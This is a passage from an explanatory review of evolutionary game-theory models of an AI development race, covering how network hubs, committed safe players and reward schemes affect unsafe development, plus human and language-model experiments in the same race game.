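
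Scale-free networks reduced UNSAFE behaviour in almost all parts of the early regime. SAFE players took over much of the dilemma zone, but towards its lower end, where disasters are less likely, the network did not improve the outcome. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulation would still be necessary there. The effect was stronger on the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin networks, most visibly at intermediate risks such as 0.5 and 0.65. The lattice with diagonal links also has a good deal of clustering but no hubs, and SAFE behaviour gained almost nothing on it, so clustering seems to help in this race only when there are hubs as well.

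The team also divided players into three classes by number of links. Hubs were players with at least a third as many links as the best-connected player. At disaster probabilities of 0.65 and 0.78, the hubs were clearly safer than everyone else. In the innovation zone, however, the hubs led the move to UNSAFE behaviour.

In the late regime, the dilemma is reversed. With a detection probability of 0.6, everyone in a well-mixed population becomes SAFE, even though at disaster probabilities below 0.22 the players would get higher payoffs if everyone were UNSAFE. Scale-free networks increased UNSAFE behaviour below that boundary, so a regulator would have less reason to encourage risk-taking. But some UNSAFE behaviour persisted above the boundary, where SAFE is better for the players. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe this as a rare drawback of unequal networks. They also report that hubs tended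 to be UNSAFE whichever behaviour was collectively better.

### What copying does to a hub's income

Hubs have this effect because their many links give them higher payoffs. In the early regime, at a disaster probability of 0.5, a hub with 60 links and half its neighbours SAFE earns 30 × 51 + 30 × 1.8 = 1,584 if it is SAFE and 30 × 75.6 + 30 × 38.25 = 3,415.5 if it is UNSAFE. A neighbour with only two links can earn at most 151.2, so it will copy the hub whichever strategy the hub uses, and the hub will not copy it.

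An UNSAFE hub earns 75.6 from a SAFE neighbour but only 38.25 once that neighbour copies it. When all 60 neighbours have copied it, its total is 2,295. A SAFE hub still earns 51 from each neighbour that started SAFE, and its income from each of the others rises from 1.8 to 51 once they copy it, which brings its total to 3,060. The UNSAFE hub starts with more than twice the SAFE hub's income but falls behind because its neighbours copy it.

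The rest depends on how hubs compare with one another. Suppose two hubs, each with 60 links, are neighbours, and all their other neighbours have copied them. The SAFE hub earns 59 × 51 + 1.8 = 3,010.8 and the UNSAFE hub earns 59 × 38.25 + 75.6 = 2,332.35. If the UNSAFE hub now looks at the SAFE one, it switches, and its followers soon switch too. An earlier comparison would have favoured UNSAFE, but followers usually adjust before the hubs compare, because a player with two links looks at the hub every second time it reconsiders its strategy, whereas a hub with 60 links looks at any particular neighbour once in 60 times.

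The same calculation can be done for two neighbours with fewer links. If both have the same number of links, and each player's other neighbours all use the same strategy as that player, the SAFE player does better only when each has at least seven links. With four links each, the sums are the same as at the edge of a SAFE group on the lattice, and the SAFE player loses.

However, hubs rarely have equal numbers of links. When both have converted their neighbours, an UNSAFE hub out-earns a SAFE one if it has over a third more links, because 51/38.25 is 1.33. The advantage it needs rises with the probability of disaster, from less than 3 per cent at a probability of 0.35, near the bottom of the dilemma zone, to about 90 per cent at 0.65. This fits the simulations, in which the network did not help at the low end of the zone. When the two strategies earn a hub nearly the same, the best-connected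 player earns the most whatever strategy it started with, and the others follow it. Kleineberg (2017), in *Evolutionary games on scale-free multiplex networks*, found an extreme version of this in cooperation games, where hubs could dominate so completely that payoffs became irrelevant.

In the late regime, too, a hub does best with the strategy that earns the most when its neighbours also use it. At a disaster probability of 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.6, a hub whose neighbours all copy it earns 1.16 per link if it is UNSAFE and 1.01 if it is SAFE. When the disaster probability is 0.3, SAFE is better, but only by 1.01 to 0.90, so an UNSAFE hub needs just 12 per cent more links than a SAFE one to stay ahead. This probably explains at least part of the UNSAFE behaviour that persisted where SAFE was better for all.

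### Where the idea comes from

The mechanism comes from research on cooperation. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) studied three games in which players cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. If a cooperator has N₁ neighbours, a defector has N₂, and N_D of each player's neighbours are defectors, the cooperator earns N₁ + (S − 1)N_D and the defector earns (N₂ − N_D)T. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, the game's payoffs determine who earns more. When N₁ is larger than N₂, the cooperator can earn more just by playing more often.

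In simulations with 10,000 players, Santos and colleagues found that cooperation increased in all three games as links became more unequally distributed among players. The arrangement of the links also mattered, since cooperation did better on Barabási–Albert networks than on networks where each player had the same number of links as before but the links were random. The oldest players in a Barabási–Albert network become its largest hubs and tend to be directly linked to one another. In the race, a SAFE hub can convert an UNSAFE hub quickly only if the two are directly linked.

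Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, also showed that when neighbours on an unequal network play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, the population as a whole can behave as if it were playing a coordination game, in which players tend to end up all doing the same thing. The race is a prisoner's dilemma at a disaster probability of 0.5, so something similar may happen there. If it does, a reported average of 40 per cent UNSAFE players could mean that 100 of the 250 runs ended with everyone UNSAFE and 150 with everyone SAFE. For a regulator, this would be quite different from a stable mixture of the two.

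Researchers disagree about how much hubs contribute to cooperation. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found that under certain conditions tightly knit groups of cooperators sustained cooperation better than the best-connected players did, and that unequal numbers of connections could hinder it. His games were social dilemmas without a prize or a finishing line, but his results are a reason not to assume that inequality between players is beneficial in itself. Cimpeanu and colleagues come close to assuming this when they suggest increasing the diversity of connections to relieve the tensions of a race.

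### Dividing by the number of links

Hubs are influential because the model adds up each player's payoffs across its links. If each total is instead divided by the player's number of links, a SAFE hub with equal numbers of SAFE and UNSAFE neighbours scores (51 + 1.8)/2 = 26.4. An UNSAFE neighbour with two links gets 75.6 from the hub and at least 38.25 from its other neighbour, so it scores at least 56.9 and the hub now copies it.

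When Cimpeanu and colleagues repeated their simulations with payoffs averaged in this way, scale-free networks behaved much like the lattice and the complete graph. SAFE behaviour improved slightly in the early dilemma zone. In part of the late regime where UNSAFE behaviour was undesirable, averaging led to more of it than on the lattice or the complete graph.

In a different experiment, Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, also found that the outcome depends on whether payoffs are summed or averaged. They began with a population of defectors and let occasional random changes introduce cooperators. Cooperation was much more successful with summed payoffs than with averaged ones. With averaged payoffs, players with few links became more important in spreading cooperation. Giving everyone more links reduced cooperation when payoffs were summed and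 increased it when they were averaged.

When each player's payoffs are summed, subtracting the same amount from every payoff makes no difference on a lattice, because each player loses the same total. On a scale-free network, however, a hub with 60 links loses thirty times as much as a player with two. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) describes this problem and proposes a compromise between the two measures, which produced more cooperation than averaging but less than summing.

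A fixed cost of taking part in each game has this effect. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, found that even a relatively small cost eliminated the benefit of unequal networks. Well-connected players then earned less than others, and players copied those with few contacts instead.

The cost would have to be fairly large in the AI race, because the payoffs are well above zero. A SAFE hub in an evenly divided neighbourhood loses money only if entering a race costs more than 26.4 per round, about half of what two SAFE players each earn. But the hub's influence does depend on where zero is set. If the race payoffs are shifted and rescaled so that a SAFE pair earns 1 each and an UNSAFE pair 0, as in the games of Santos and colleagues, T is about 2.9 and S about −2.9, while their simulations went no further than T = 2 and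 S = −1. On the rescaled payoffs, a SAFE hub with 30 SAFE and 30 UNSAFE neighbours would total about −56 and would copy almost anyone. The hub in the race simulations is influential because every race is worth entering, even one between two UNSAFE players.

Whether a model of firms should sum or average payoffs depends on what imitators look at. Managers who copy the company with the largest profits are comparing totals, while investors who look at the return on each project are comparing something closer to an average. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* points out that averaging avoids the problem with the zero point but may artificially weaken the effect of the network. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that averaging could represent the cost of maintaining links. Since real projects cost money to run, the summed version probably favours hubs more than the averaged version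 does, and is best treated as one end of a range.

### Rivals who are also followers

Cimpeanu and colleagues state that every link in their simulations is both a competition link and an imitation link. But they justify their interest in unequal networks partly with studies of research alliances between firms and co-authorship between scientists, which are collaboration links. In the simulations nobody shares knowledge, and a hub develops its technology no faster than anyone else with the same strategy. Rivalries between firms may not form a scale-free network even if their alliances do.

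The mechanism depends on this double role. An UNSAFE hub loses income because the players who copy it are also its rivals. If it competed with one group of firms, all SAFE, and only firms outside that group copied it, it would keep earning 75.6 per link, however many imitators it had, until UNSAFE behaviour reached its rivals by some other route. A successful company whose imitators are mainly outside its own market could therefore spread unsafe practices for a long time without losing income.

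Kleineberg studied networks with several layers, in which the same players have different links in each layer. Depending on how the layers were related, clusters of cooperators in different layers could overlap and protect cooperation, or hubs (players with many links) could control the outcome regardless of payoffs. His games did not include a race, and simulating SAFE and UNSAFE developers on such networks would be a natural next step.

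In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), links carry advances between groups of AI developers. The paper measures how far advances generate further advances, and progress becomes self-sustaining when this measure passes 1. In one scenario, none of the competing blocs could sustain accelerating progress alone, but transfers between the leading blocs raise the measure to about 1.15. AI with general human-level ability arrives after about nine years, earlier than in the other scenarios, because rivalry increases research effort. Superintelligence takes another 4.4 years, longer than in a scenario with more open exchange. The paper uses these scenarios to separate mechanisms, and the dates are not forecasts. The scenarios do show that the pattern of links can affect when a technology arrives, which Cimpeanu and colleagues' model leaves out.

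Copying may also be the wrong way to describe how rivals influence each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended strongly on what their rival had just done, which is impossible for players with unconditional strategies.

### Two thousand prizes

A network of 1,000 players with an average degree of 4 has about 2,000 links, and therefore about 2,000 races, each with its own prize. A hub with 60 links competes for 60 of these prizes. This could describe a large company that sells in many markets and meets a different rival in each, and Cimpeanu and colleagues mention that some companies compete in several markets and others in only a few. It does not describe developers who are all trying to be first to the same technology.

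On the scale-free networks, having many rivals makes a developer rich and, when risk is high, leads it to develop safely. Additional rivals have the opposite effect in the N-player version of Han and colleagues' race, where they widen the early dilemma zone. The effects differ because each extra rival on the network brings another prize, while in the N-player race all the rivals compete for a single one.

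Because the races are separate, no player wins overall. Cimpeanu and colleagues write that some players may be pivotal for "a global outcome", which here means the share of players who are UNSAFE. A hub can change that share by being copied, whether or not it ever finishes first.

Pham and colleagues model two to five companies competing in one race for one prize, but without a network. To add a network, researchers could borrow the design of *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024), in which every player organises a game for itself and all its neighbours, so a player with k links takes part in k + 1 games. If each group competed for one prize, a hub would still enter many races, but the race around the hub would be very crowded. The crowding would favour UNSAFE behaviour, while the hub's high total income would favour whichever strategy had the highest payoff when others copied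 it. Finding out which effect was stronger would require a simulation.

The outcome could also change if one safety cost covered several races. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* reports simulations on scale-free networks with the same number of players and the same average degree. Cooperators did far better when they paid one fixed cost spread over all their games than when they paid the full cost in each. Some safety work has this kind of shared cost, such as a testing team that serves all of a company's products. In the late regime with a detection probability of 0.6, paying c once per player would raise the average payoff in an all-SAFE population from about 1 to about 1.75 per link. An all-UNSAFE population would earn at most 1.29 per link, even with no risk of disaster, so the reversed dilemma would disappear.

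In both kinds of model, a developer is either fully safe or fully unsafe. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of research, notes this restriction and identifies the combined effect of incentives and voluntary commitments on networks as an open question.

### Copying without mistakes

Cimpeanu and colleagues chose β = 1 partly because laboratory experiments on imitation support a value of that order. But β multiplies a difference in payoffs, so its effect depends on the units. When payoffs differ by 1, chance still has a large effect on whether a player copies its neighbour. At the edge of the SAFE group on the lattice, the payoffs differ by more than 35, and the chance that the SAFE player will not copy its UNSAFE neighbour is less than one in a thousand trillion. Between a hub and a player with two links,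 the difference can be in the thousands. In the early regime, players in effect always copy a neighbour who earns more and never one who earns less. Payoffs in the late regime are around 1 per link, so chance affects copying among players with few links, but much less among hubs.

Copying this precise would be less of a problem if real companies saw only average results, as players do in the model. The model's payoffs already include the probability of disaster, so no disaster strikes during a simulation. At a disaster probability of 0.5, every UNSAFE player receives half its winnings. Real companies see what happened to their competitors. An UNSAFE hub that had avoided disaster would earn 76.5 per link from UNSAFE neighbours, compared with 51 for a SAFE hub among SAFE neighbours, so anyone comparing the two would copy the UNSAFE hub. Half of all UNSAFE hubs would avoid disaster, and the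 advantage of SAFE hubs in the simulations could well disappear. This seems a more serious objection than the exact value of β.

Lower values of β would add noise, but we would still have to choose how to measure success. *Public goods games on any population structure* considers the limit in which payoffs have very little influence on copying. In that limit, summed and averaged payoffs are equivalent if all players have the same number of links, but they still differ on networks where some players have more links than others.

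When players hardly ever copy someone less successful and never experiment, the initial share of SAFE players can also determine the result. At a disaster probability of 0.7, UNSAFE behaviour takes over a complete graph that starts evenly split. If 85 of the 100 players began SAFE, they would earn more than the other 15, who would then switch to SAFE. A simulation that always starts from an even split cannot distinguish a population that would never become safe from one that needs more SAFE players at the start.

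On a scale-free network, it also matters which players belong to that group. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* tested how well cooperation withstood sudden changes of strategy when payoffs were summed. Cooperation was generally stable, but when the changes targeted the hubs, many runs did not return to their original state within the simulated time.

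## When a few well-connected players change everyone's behaviour

Sudden changes at the hubs can unsettle a population even when the hubs can change back. In the second half of their race study, Cimpeanu and colleagues examined players whose choice is fixed. A committed safe player chooses SAFE whatever it earns, although others can still copy it. Researchers also call such players "zealots" or "pathological players". A committed safe player could represent a company that is strictly regulated or whose owners refuse to take risks.

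### Converting players from the top down

The team divided the players below the hubs into a medium class, with at least the average of 4 links, and a low class, with fewer. In a Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 players, the formula for the distribution of links implies about 700 players in the low class, about 290 in the medium class and about ten hubs.

In each of four cases, Cimpeanu and colleagues then made players permanently SAFE one after another, starting with the largest hub and working down through the best-connected tenth of the population.

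| Race | Probability of disaster | Better for the developers | Effect of the conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | SAFE | UNSAFE play falls sharply with the hubs, less with the first medium players, then levels off |
| Early | 0.1 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE play falls gradually |
| Late | 0.3 | SAFE | One committed hub usually makes everyone SAFE |
| Late | 0.1 | UNSAFE | A very small number of committed hubs also makes nearly everyone SAFE |

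In the first case, the drop was larger on the networks with high clustering. As a check, the team converted the same hundred or so players in a different order, starting with the best-connected medium players and leaving the largest hub until last, and the steep early gain in safety disappeared. So the number of committed players matters less than which players they are.

In the late regime, a single committed player (0.1 per cent of the population) in the largest hub was enough to make everyone SAFE in most runs. At a disaster probability of 0.1, developers earn less this way than if all were UNSAFE. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that conditional players, who match their rivals' behaviour, might remove this drawback, but their simulations did not include any.

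Committed players had very little influence in a well-mixed population, even when they made up 10 per cent of it, and results on lattices were nearly identical. In the early regime, this follows from the payoffs. If the other players start evenly split, the committed ones raise the initial share of SAFE players from 50 to 55 per cent. This lowers the disaster probability at which SAFE behaviour takes over from about 0.77 to about 0.75, leaving most of the dilemma zone unchanged.

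### Why others follow a hub that never switches

Like any hub, a committed one has many neighbours who can copy it, and it usually earns far more than they do. But early in the race, an ordinary SAFE hub will switch to UNSAFE if it compares itself with an UNSAFE hub before their followers have adjusted. Commitment prevents this switch, and once the followers have adjusted, the comparison favours SAFE. *How Social Network Structure Impacts the Ability of Zealots* (2024) describes a zealot as a point whose links all lead away from it. In the race, commitment makes the hub's imitation links one-way in this sense, while its competition links still run in both directions.

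The payoffs also show a limit to a hub's influence that doesn't appear in the simulations, which always start with about half the players SAFE. In the early race with a disaster probability of 0.5, a hub committed to SAFE whose 60 neighbours are all UNSAFE earns 60 × 1.8 = 108. A neighbour with one link to the hub and one to another UNSAFE player earns 75.6 + 38.25 = 113.85, so it has no reason to copy the hub. If the hub had one SAFE neighbour, it would earn 157.2 and the smallest players would begin to copy it. In an industry where nearly everyone already cuts corners on safety, one committed company might achieve nothing, while two that compete directly with each other could start a change.

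At a disaster probability of 0.1, an UNSAFE hub surrounded by UNSAFE followers earns 68.85 per link, while a SAFE hub surrounded by SAFE followers earns 51. Small neighbours copy a hub committed to SAFE, but another hub does so only if the committed one has about 35 per cent more links. This fits the gradual decline in the UNSAFE share in the second case. Part of that decline comes from the converted players themselves, since converting a hundred UNSAFE players out of a thousand lowers the UNSAFE share by ten percentage points even if nobody follows them.

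The late regime is different because a SAFE player earns more from an UNSAFE neighbour (2.04) than from a SAFE one (1.01). A hub committed to SAFE with 60 UNSAFE neighbours earns about 122, compared with 70 or less for an UNSAFE hub in the same position. It earns the most before anyone has copied it, so it doesn't need SAFE players around it at the start. It also ensures that SAFE behaviour can never die out, whereas UNSAFE behaviour can, which is probably why one player is enough.

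Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried giving committed players outside help in the early regime. They made a random tenth of the hubs on highly clustered networks committed, or about one player by the estimate above, and gave it an extra income of either 200 or ten million per round. The smaller sum represents faster development, and the larger one guarantees that any neighbour who looks at the player will copy it. Safety improved only slightly. The extra income goes only to the committed player, so its followers stay as poor as before and can easily go back to copying an UNSAFE hub. The team concluded that such a small minority could not entirely remove the tensions of the race.

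### A hub committed to UNSAFE

A large company might be just as firmly committed to speed. The study tested committed unsafe players only in well-mixed populations, where they too had very little effect, so its results do not show how such a player would affect others as a hub.

The payoffs suggest that a hub committed to UNSAFE could do considerable harm. At a disaster probability of 0.5, an UNSAFE hub with 60 SAFE neighbours earns 4,536 per round, while a SAFE hub among SAFE neighbours earns 3,060. As the UNSAFE hub's neighbours copy it, its income falls by about half. An ordinary hub would probably then switch to SAFE, but a committed one stays UNSAFE. Some of its neighbours will return to SAFE by copying other players, and each one that does raises the hub's income again. While more than about a third of its neighbours are SAFE, it earns more than a SAFE hub of the same size, which may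 then copy it. At the very least, the population can never become entirely safe.

The danger is smaller when disaster is more likely. Above a disaster probability of about 0.66, an UNSAFE hub earns less per link than a SAFE hub with SAFE neighbours, even if all of the UNSAFE hub's neighbours are SAFE and it can exploit them. It can then influence other hubs only if it has more links than they do.

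*On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem* (2024) reports a similar effect for a simpler kind of copying, in a population choosing between two options of different quality on a scale-free network. Zealots for the worse option could win over a majority if they occupied hubs with at least 60 links, the network was unequal enough and the options were close in quality. Zealots with only eight links could not. Because these agents copied opinions without comparing incomes, the result supports the general point about position but not the particular figures for the race.

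If some companies commit to SAFE and others to UNSAFE, neither side may prevail. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) analyses a well-mixed population in which players earn α when they meet someone with their own strategy and 1 − α otherwise. Half of the committed players, or zealots, support each strategy. When α is above one half, a majority for either side can last only if zealots make up less than 1 − 1/(2α) of the population. With α = 0.75, the limit is one third. Above that limit, the population always settles into an even mixture.

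### How many committed players are enough

Whether a small group can tip a population depends first on the game. In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) added players who always cooperate to well-mixed populations. In a stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect, cooperation could jump from almost nobody to everybody once the committed share passed a threshold. With the same rule for copying other players' strategies, they found no threshold in the prisoner's dilemma. In the hawk–dove game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, committed cooperators could reduce cooperation among the rest, because defectors exploited them.

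In the early dilemma zone, the race is a prisoner's dilemma below a disaster probability of about 0.67 and resembles a stag hunt above it. So in a well-mixed population, a tipping point should exist only near the top of the zone, and it may be too high to reach. At a probability of 0.7, SAFE has the higher payoff only if about 79 per cent of players choose it. If the other players start evenly split, about 58 per cent of all players would have to be committed to SAFE to reach that share.

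The threshold also depends on how closely players follow payoffs (β). For the stag hunt in an infinite population, Cardillo and Masuda calculated a threshold of about 8 per cent at β = 1 and about 40 per cent at β = 10, and found none at β = 100. Their payoffs were around 1, but those in the early race are in the tens, so β = 1 in the race is closer to β = 100 in their model. Cimpeanu and colleagues likewise suspected that committed players would matter in well-mixed populations only at a much lower β.

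Cardillo and Masuda found a tipping point in the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks when committed players made up about 25 per cent of the population. This is a much larger minority than the ten or so hubs that made most of the difference in the race. But they placed their committed players at random and started all the others as defectors. Both choices make it harder to tip the population, as the committed hub with 60 UNSAFE neighbours illustrates. When they divided each player's payoff by its number of links, the results hardly depended on the network.

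Targeting can matter even if players do not copy one another. In *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), each player in a coordination game chooses the best response to its neighbours' current actions. Sixteen committed players changed the whole population's behaviour when they had the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that counts a player's links but gives more weight to links with central players. When the sixteen had the lowest centrality, only a few others joined them.

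Well-connected players can sometimes raise cooperation without being permanently committed to it. *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023) describes simulations with 2,500 players who can change both their strategy and the game they play. When players seldom changed games, starting with cooperators on the hubs led to very high cooperation, though these cooperators were only 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the population. When players could always change games, the benefit shrank as the network became more equal.

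Adding more committed players can also weaken their effect, and the wrong kind can make others behave worse. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) studies populations in which players can deceive, tell the truth or investigate. Committed truth-tellers led the other players to deceive more, while committed investigators led them to tell the truth more. On scale-free networks, very small minorities of committed players produced a strong response. In a fully connected population, truth-telling peaked when investigators made up 20 per cent, and adding more weakened the effect. By analogy, a company that checks its rivals' safety might influence them differently from one that is only careful itself, but the race model doesn't include checking rivals as a strategy.

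### Paying a few or paying everyone

Committed players cost nothing in the simulations, but a real company may need to be paid or forced to commit. The payoffs allow a rough estimate of the price. In an early race where everyone plays SAFE and the probability of disaster is 0.5, a player that switches to UNSAFE gains 24.6 per link at first. Matching that gain would cost 1,476 per round for a hub with 60 links, and about 98,000 for the whole population of 1,000. The ten largest hubs together would cost roughly 8,000, or 8 per cent of the amount for the whole population.

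Simulations of reward schemes gave less favourable results. In *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (2023), Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, who also worked on the race study, modelled an outside investor who adds a fixed sum to the payoffs of selected cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma. The investor could reward cooperators when cooperation was rare in the population or among their neighbours, or when they had many links.

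Small rewards spread over many cooperators sometimes left more defectors than no rewards at all. The rewards kept isolated cooperators alive among defectors, who exploited them and then invaded larger cooperative groups. This cycle could repeat until the budget ran out. When players always copied their most successful neighbour, paying only hubs avoided this problem. But swaying a hub took a very large sum, and paying hubs did little to improve the outcome on networks with low clustering. Under the Fermi rule, which makes copying partly random, the investor also had to pay players with few links to reach high cooperation. The most efficient schemes cost at most a tenth as much on highly clustered networks as on the others.

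These results are consistent with those on committed safe players because the two interventions work differently. A reward raises a cooperator's income but leaves the player free to defect, whereas commitment fixes a player's behaviour without changing its income. The comparison suggests that a subsidy is a poor substitute for a binding rule.

How much misconduct the regulator can accept also matters. *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2022) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Investing in influential players saved money if the investor settled for less fairness. That would be a serious concession where a single unsafe developer could cause a disaster for everyone.

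The best way to distribute penalties can depend on how players compare their success. In Chen and Perc's *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (2014), players on a scale-free network can contribute to a public good. If they compare total payoffs, an institution should punish well-connected defectors more heavily than others, but if they compare payoffs per link, it should punish them more lightly. The best distribution of rewards does not depend on which payoffs players compare. When joint contributions bring large benefits, the institution should give larger rewards to well-connected cooperators. A regulator who plans to fine the largest companies would therefore need to know how their competitors measure success.

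### What a regulator would have to know

Cimpeanu and colleagues argue that enforcing safety on a small, highly connected minority could ease the tensions of a race in nearly all cases, even if the regulator is unsure how the race will develop. Their simulations support this under conditions that are hard to meet in practice.

One is that the regulator can find the hubs. The reversed order of conversion shows why a mistake would matter, since dozens of players just below the top had less influence than a few at the top. Even if large companies are easy to identify, the company with the most rivals in a real industry need not be the one that others copy.

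The regulator also needs to know which regime the race is in. The argument about uncertainty has some merit in the early regime, because a few careful hubs slow the others only gradually if disasters turn out to be unlikely, and prevent a great deal of unsafe development if the risk is higher. A regulator who mistakes a late race for an early one has no such margin for error, because one committed hub can lead everyone to play SAFE when the developers would be better off taking risks. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call knowledge of the regime paramount, which is in tension with their broader claim. Someone who cares mainly about harm to the public may still accept the error, since its downside is slower innovation.

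The simulations also hold the network fixed. A committed hub stays in its 60 races no matter how many it loses, whereas a real company that kept losing to faster rivals might leave some markets and stop being a hub. Regulating only that company could then destroy the influence that the regulation depends on. The problem would be smaller if followers adjusted quickly, as they do in the model, because the hub's income would recover before it had to leave any markets.

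Most importantly, the other developers have to copy the hub. At a disaster probability of 0.5, a developer that instead calculates its best response will choose UNSAFE whatever the hub does, and it profits particularly from competing against a hub bound to SAFE. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary model with a similar result, in which adapting players became less cooperative when the fixed agents around them were cooperative enough. Exploitation is not inevitable, however, as the paper also cites experiments in which players with fixed cooperative behaviour helped to sustain cooperation among people.

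If the probability of disaster is above about 0.67, SAFE is the best response to a SAFE rival, so developers who calculate their best response might follow a rival that has committed to SAFE. The coordination game with sixteen central players shows that a well-placed minority can then tip a population without any imitation. But a developer may have rivals other than the hub. At a probability of 0.7, a developer with two rivals would choose SAFE only if both were SAFE, and one with ten rivals would do so only if at least eight were. Binding only the hub to SAFE would therefore be enough for developers with no other rival, while the rest would wait for more of their rivals to change.

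## Do players respond to rivals as the models assume?

Hubs matter in the race simulations because players copy neighbours who earn more than they do. But competitors could respond to rivals in other ways. Suppose firm E, the oldest of the five battery firms, skips a safety test. A firm that copies success waits to see whether E's profits rise before deciding whether to do the same. A firm that matches its rivals skips its own next test, whatever E earns. A firm that wants to catch up skips the test only if E's prototype is now ahead of its own. A hub's influence depends on which rule its rivals follow, and experiments with people and language models provide some evidence about that.

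### People racing in pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the original race model, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, players chose SAFE, which moved them one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 if both chose SAFE and 2 if both chose UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 and the SAFE player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100, and tied players shared it.

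Choosing UNSAFE created a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen UNSAFE half the time faced a 30 per cent risk. Two players who always chose SAFE would expect to earn 59 each, and two who always chose UNSAFE would expect about 27 each.

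Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data: that people would choose SAFE more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that a person's appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict UNSAFE choices. They found neither effect. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose UNSAFE about 56 per cent of the time. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, participants chose it 64 per cent of the time.

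The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, so its results need confirmation. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose UNSAFE after their opponent had done so. For players whose own last choice was SAFE, the coefficient was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on whether the analysis also included the player's first move.

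A coefficient in this kind of regression is a change in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A coefficient of 0.61 multiplies the odds by e^0.61, or about 1.8. For example, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing UNSAFE has a 65 per cent chance after an UNSAFE move by the opponent, and a player with an 80 per cent chance has an 88 per cent chance. This response is noticeable but far weaker than always copying the opponent.

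Matching and copying success both predict that a SAFE player will switch after facing an UNSAFE opponent, because the UNSAFE player always earned more in such a round. SAFE players' choices alone therefore cannot distinguish the two rules. The choices of players who had just chosen UNSAFE are more informative. If their opponent had chosen SAFE, they had earned 2.4, the highest payoff available, so a player who copied success would have no reason to change. Yet the coefficients imply that their odds of choosing UNSAFE again were about 2.7 times as high after facing an UNSAFE opponent as after facing a SAFE one. This fits matching better than copying success, but the regressions do not test copying success directly because they leave out players' earnings.

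The size of the effect depends on the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance to use a type of model that gives each pair its own baseline. In that type of model, the coefficient for players who had just played SAFE falls to 0.28 (p = 0.057), and the odds rise by only about a third. Some pairs may have been more inclined to play UNSAFE than others, which would make the two players' choices look more connected than they were.

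The evidence for catching up is weaker, despite the paper's title. After both players chose SAFE, each step a player was behind raised its odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a third. The result is barely significant when the analysis includes the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). A round in which only one player chooses UNSAFE opens a gap of half a step, which would raise the odds by about 16 per cent. Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, those who were ahead were instead somewhat more likely to choose it again.

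The rules also made catching up unusually attractive. A player who was far behind had only a few points to lose and faced no danger unless they caught up, whereas a real company that is losing can still cause an accident. The patent-race theories predicted that followers would give up, but in those theories more speed costs more money. In this experiment, UNSAFE was faster and earned more, so a discouraged player had no reason to slow down.

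Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results, using the Fermi rule for copying. With the rate of random changes in strategy fixed at 5 per cent, the best fit had β = 0.01, compared with β = 1 in the network simulations. At 0.01, a player copies someone who earns 60 more only about 65 per cent of the time, whereas at 1 copying is practically certain. The fit uses only the overall frequency of UNSAFE play in three groups, so it cannot show that people copied one another. If they did, differences in earnings influenced them much less than they influenced the players in the network simulations.

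### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the race. In the two-player version, each of seven models played against copies of itself. They trained a statistical model to predict a player's next choice from five facts: the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. They measured each fact's share of the total contribution to the predictions. The table shows how often each language model chose UNSAFE in the first five rounds and which fact was the best predictor.

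| Player | UNSAFE choices | Best predictor of next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in the race (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move (34%) |
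| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

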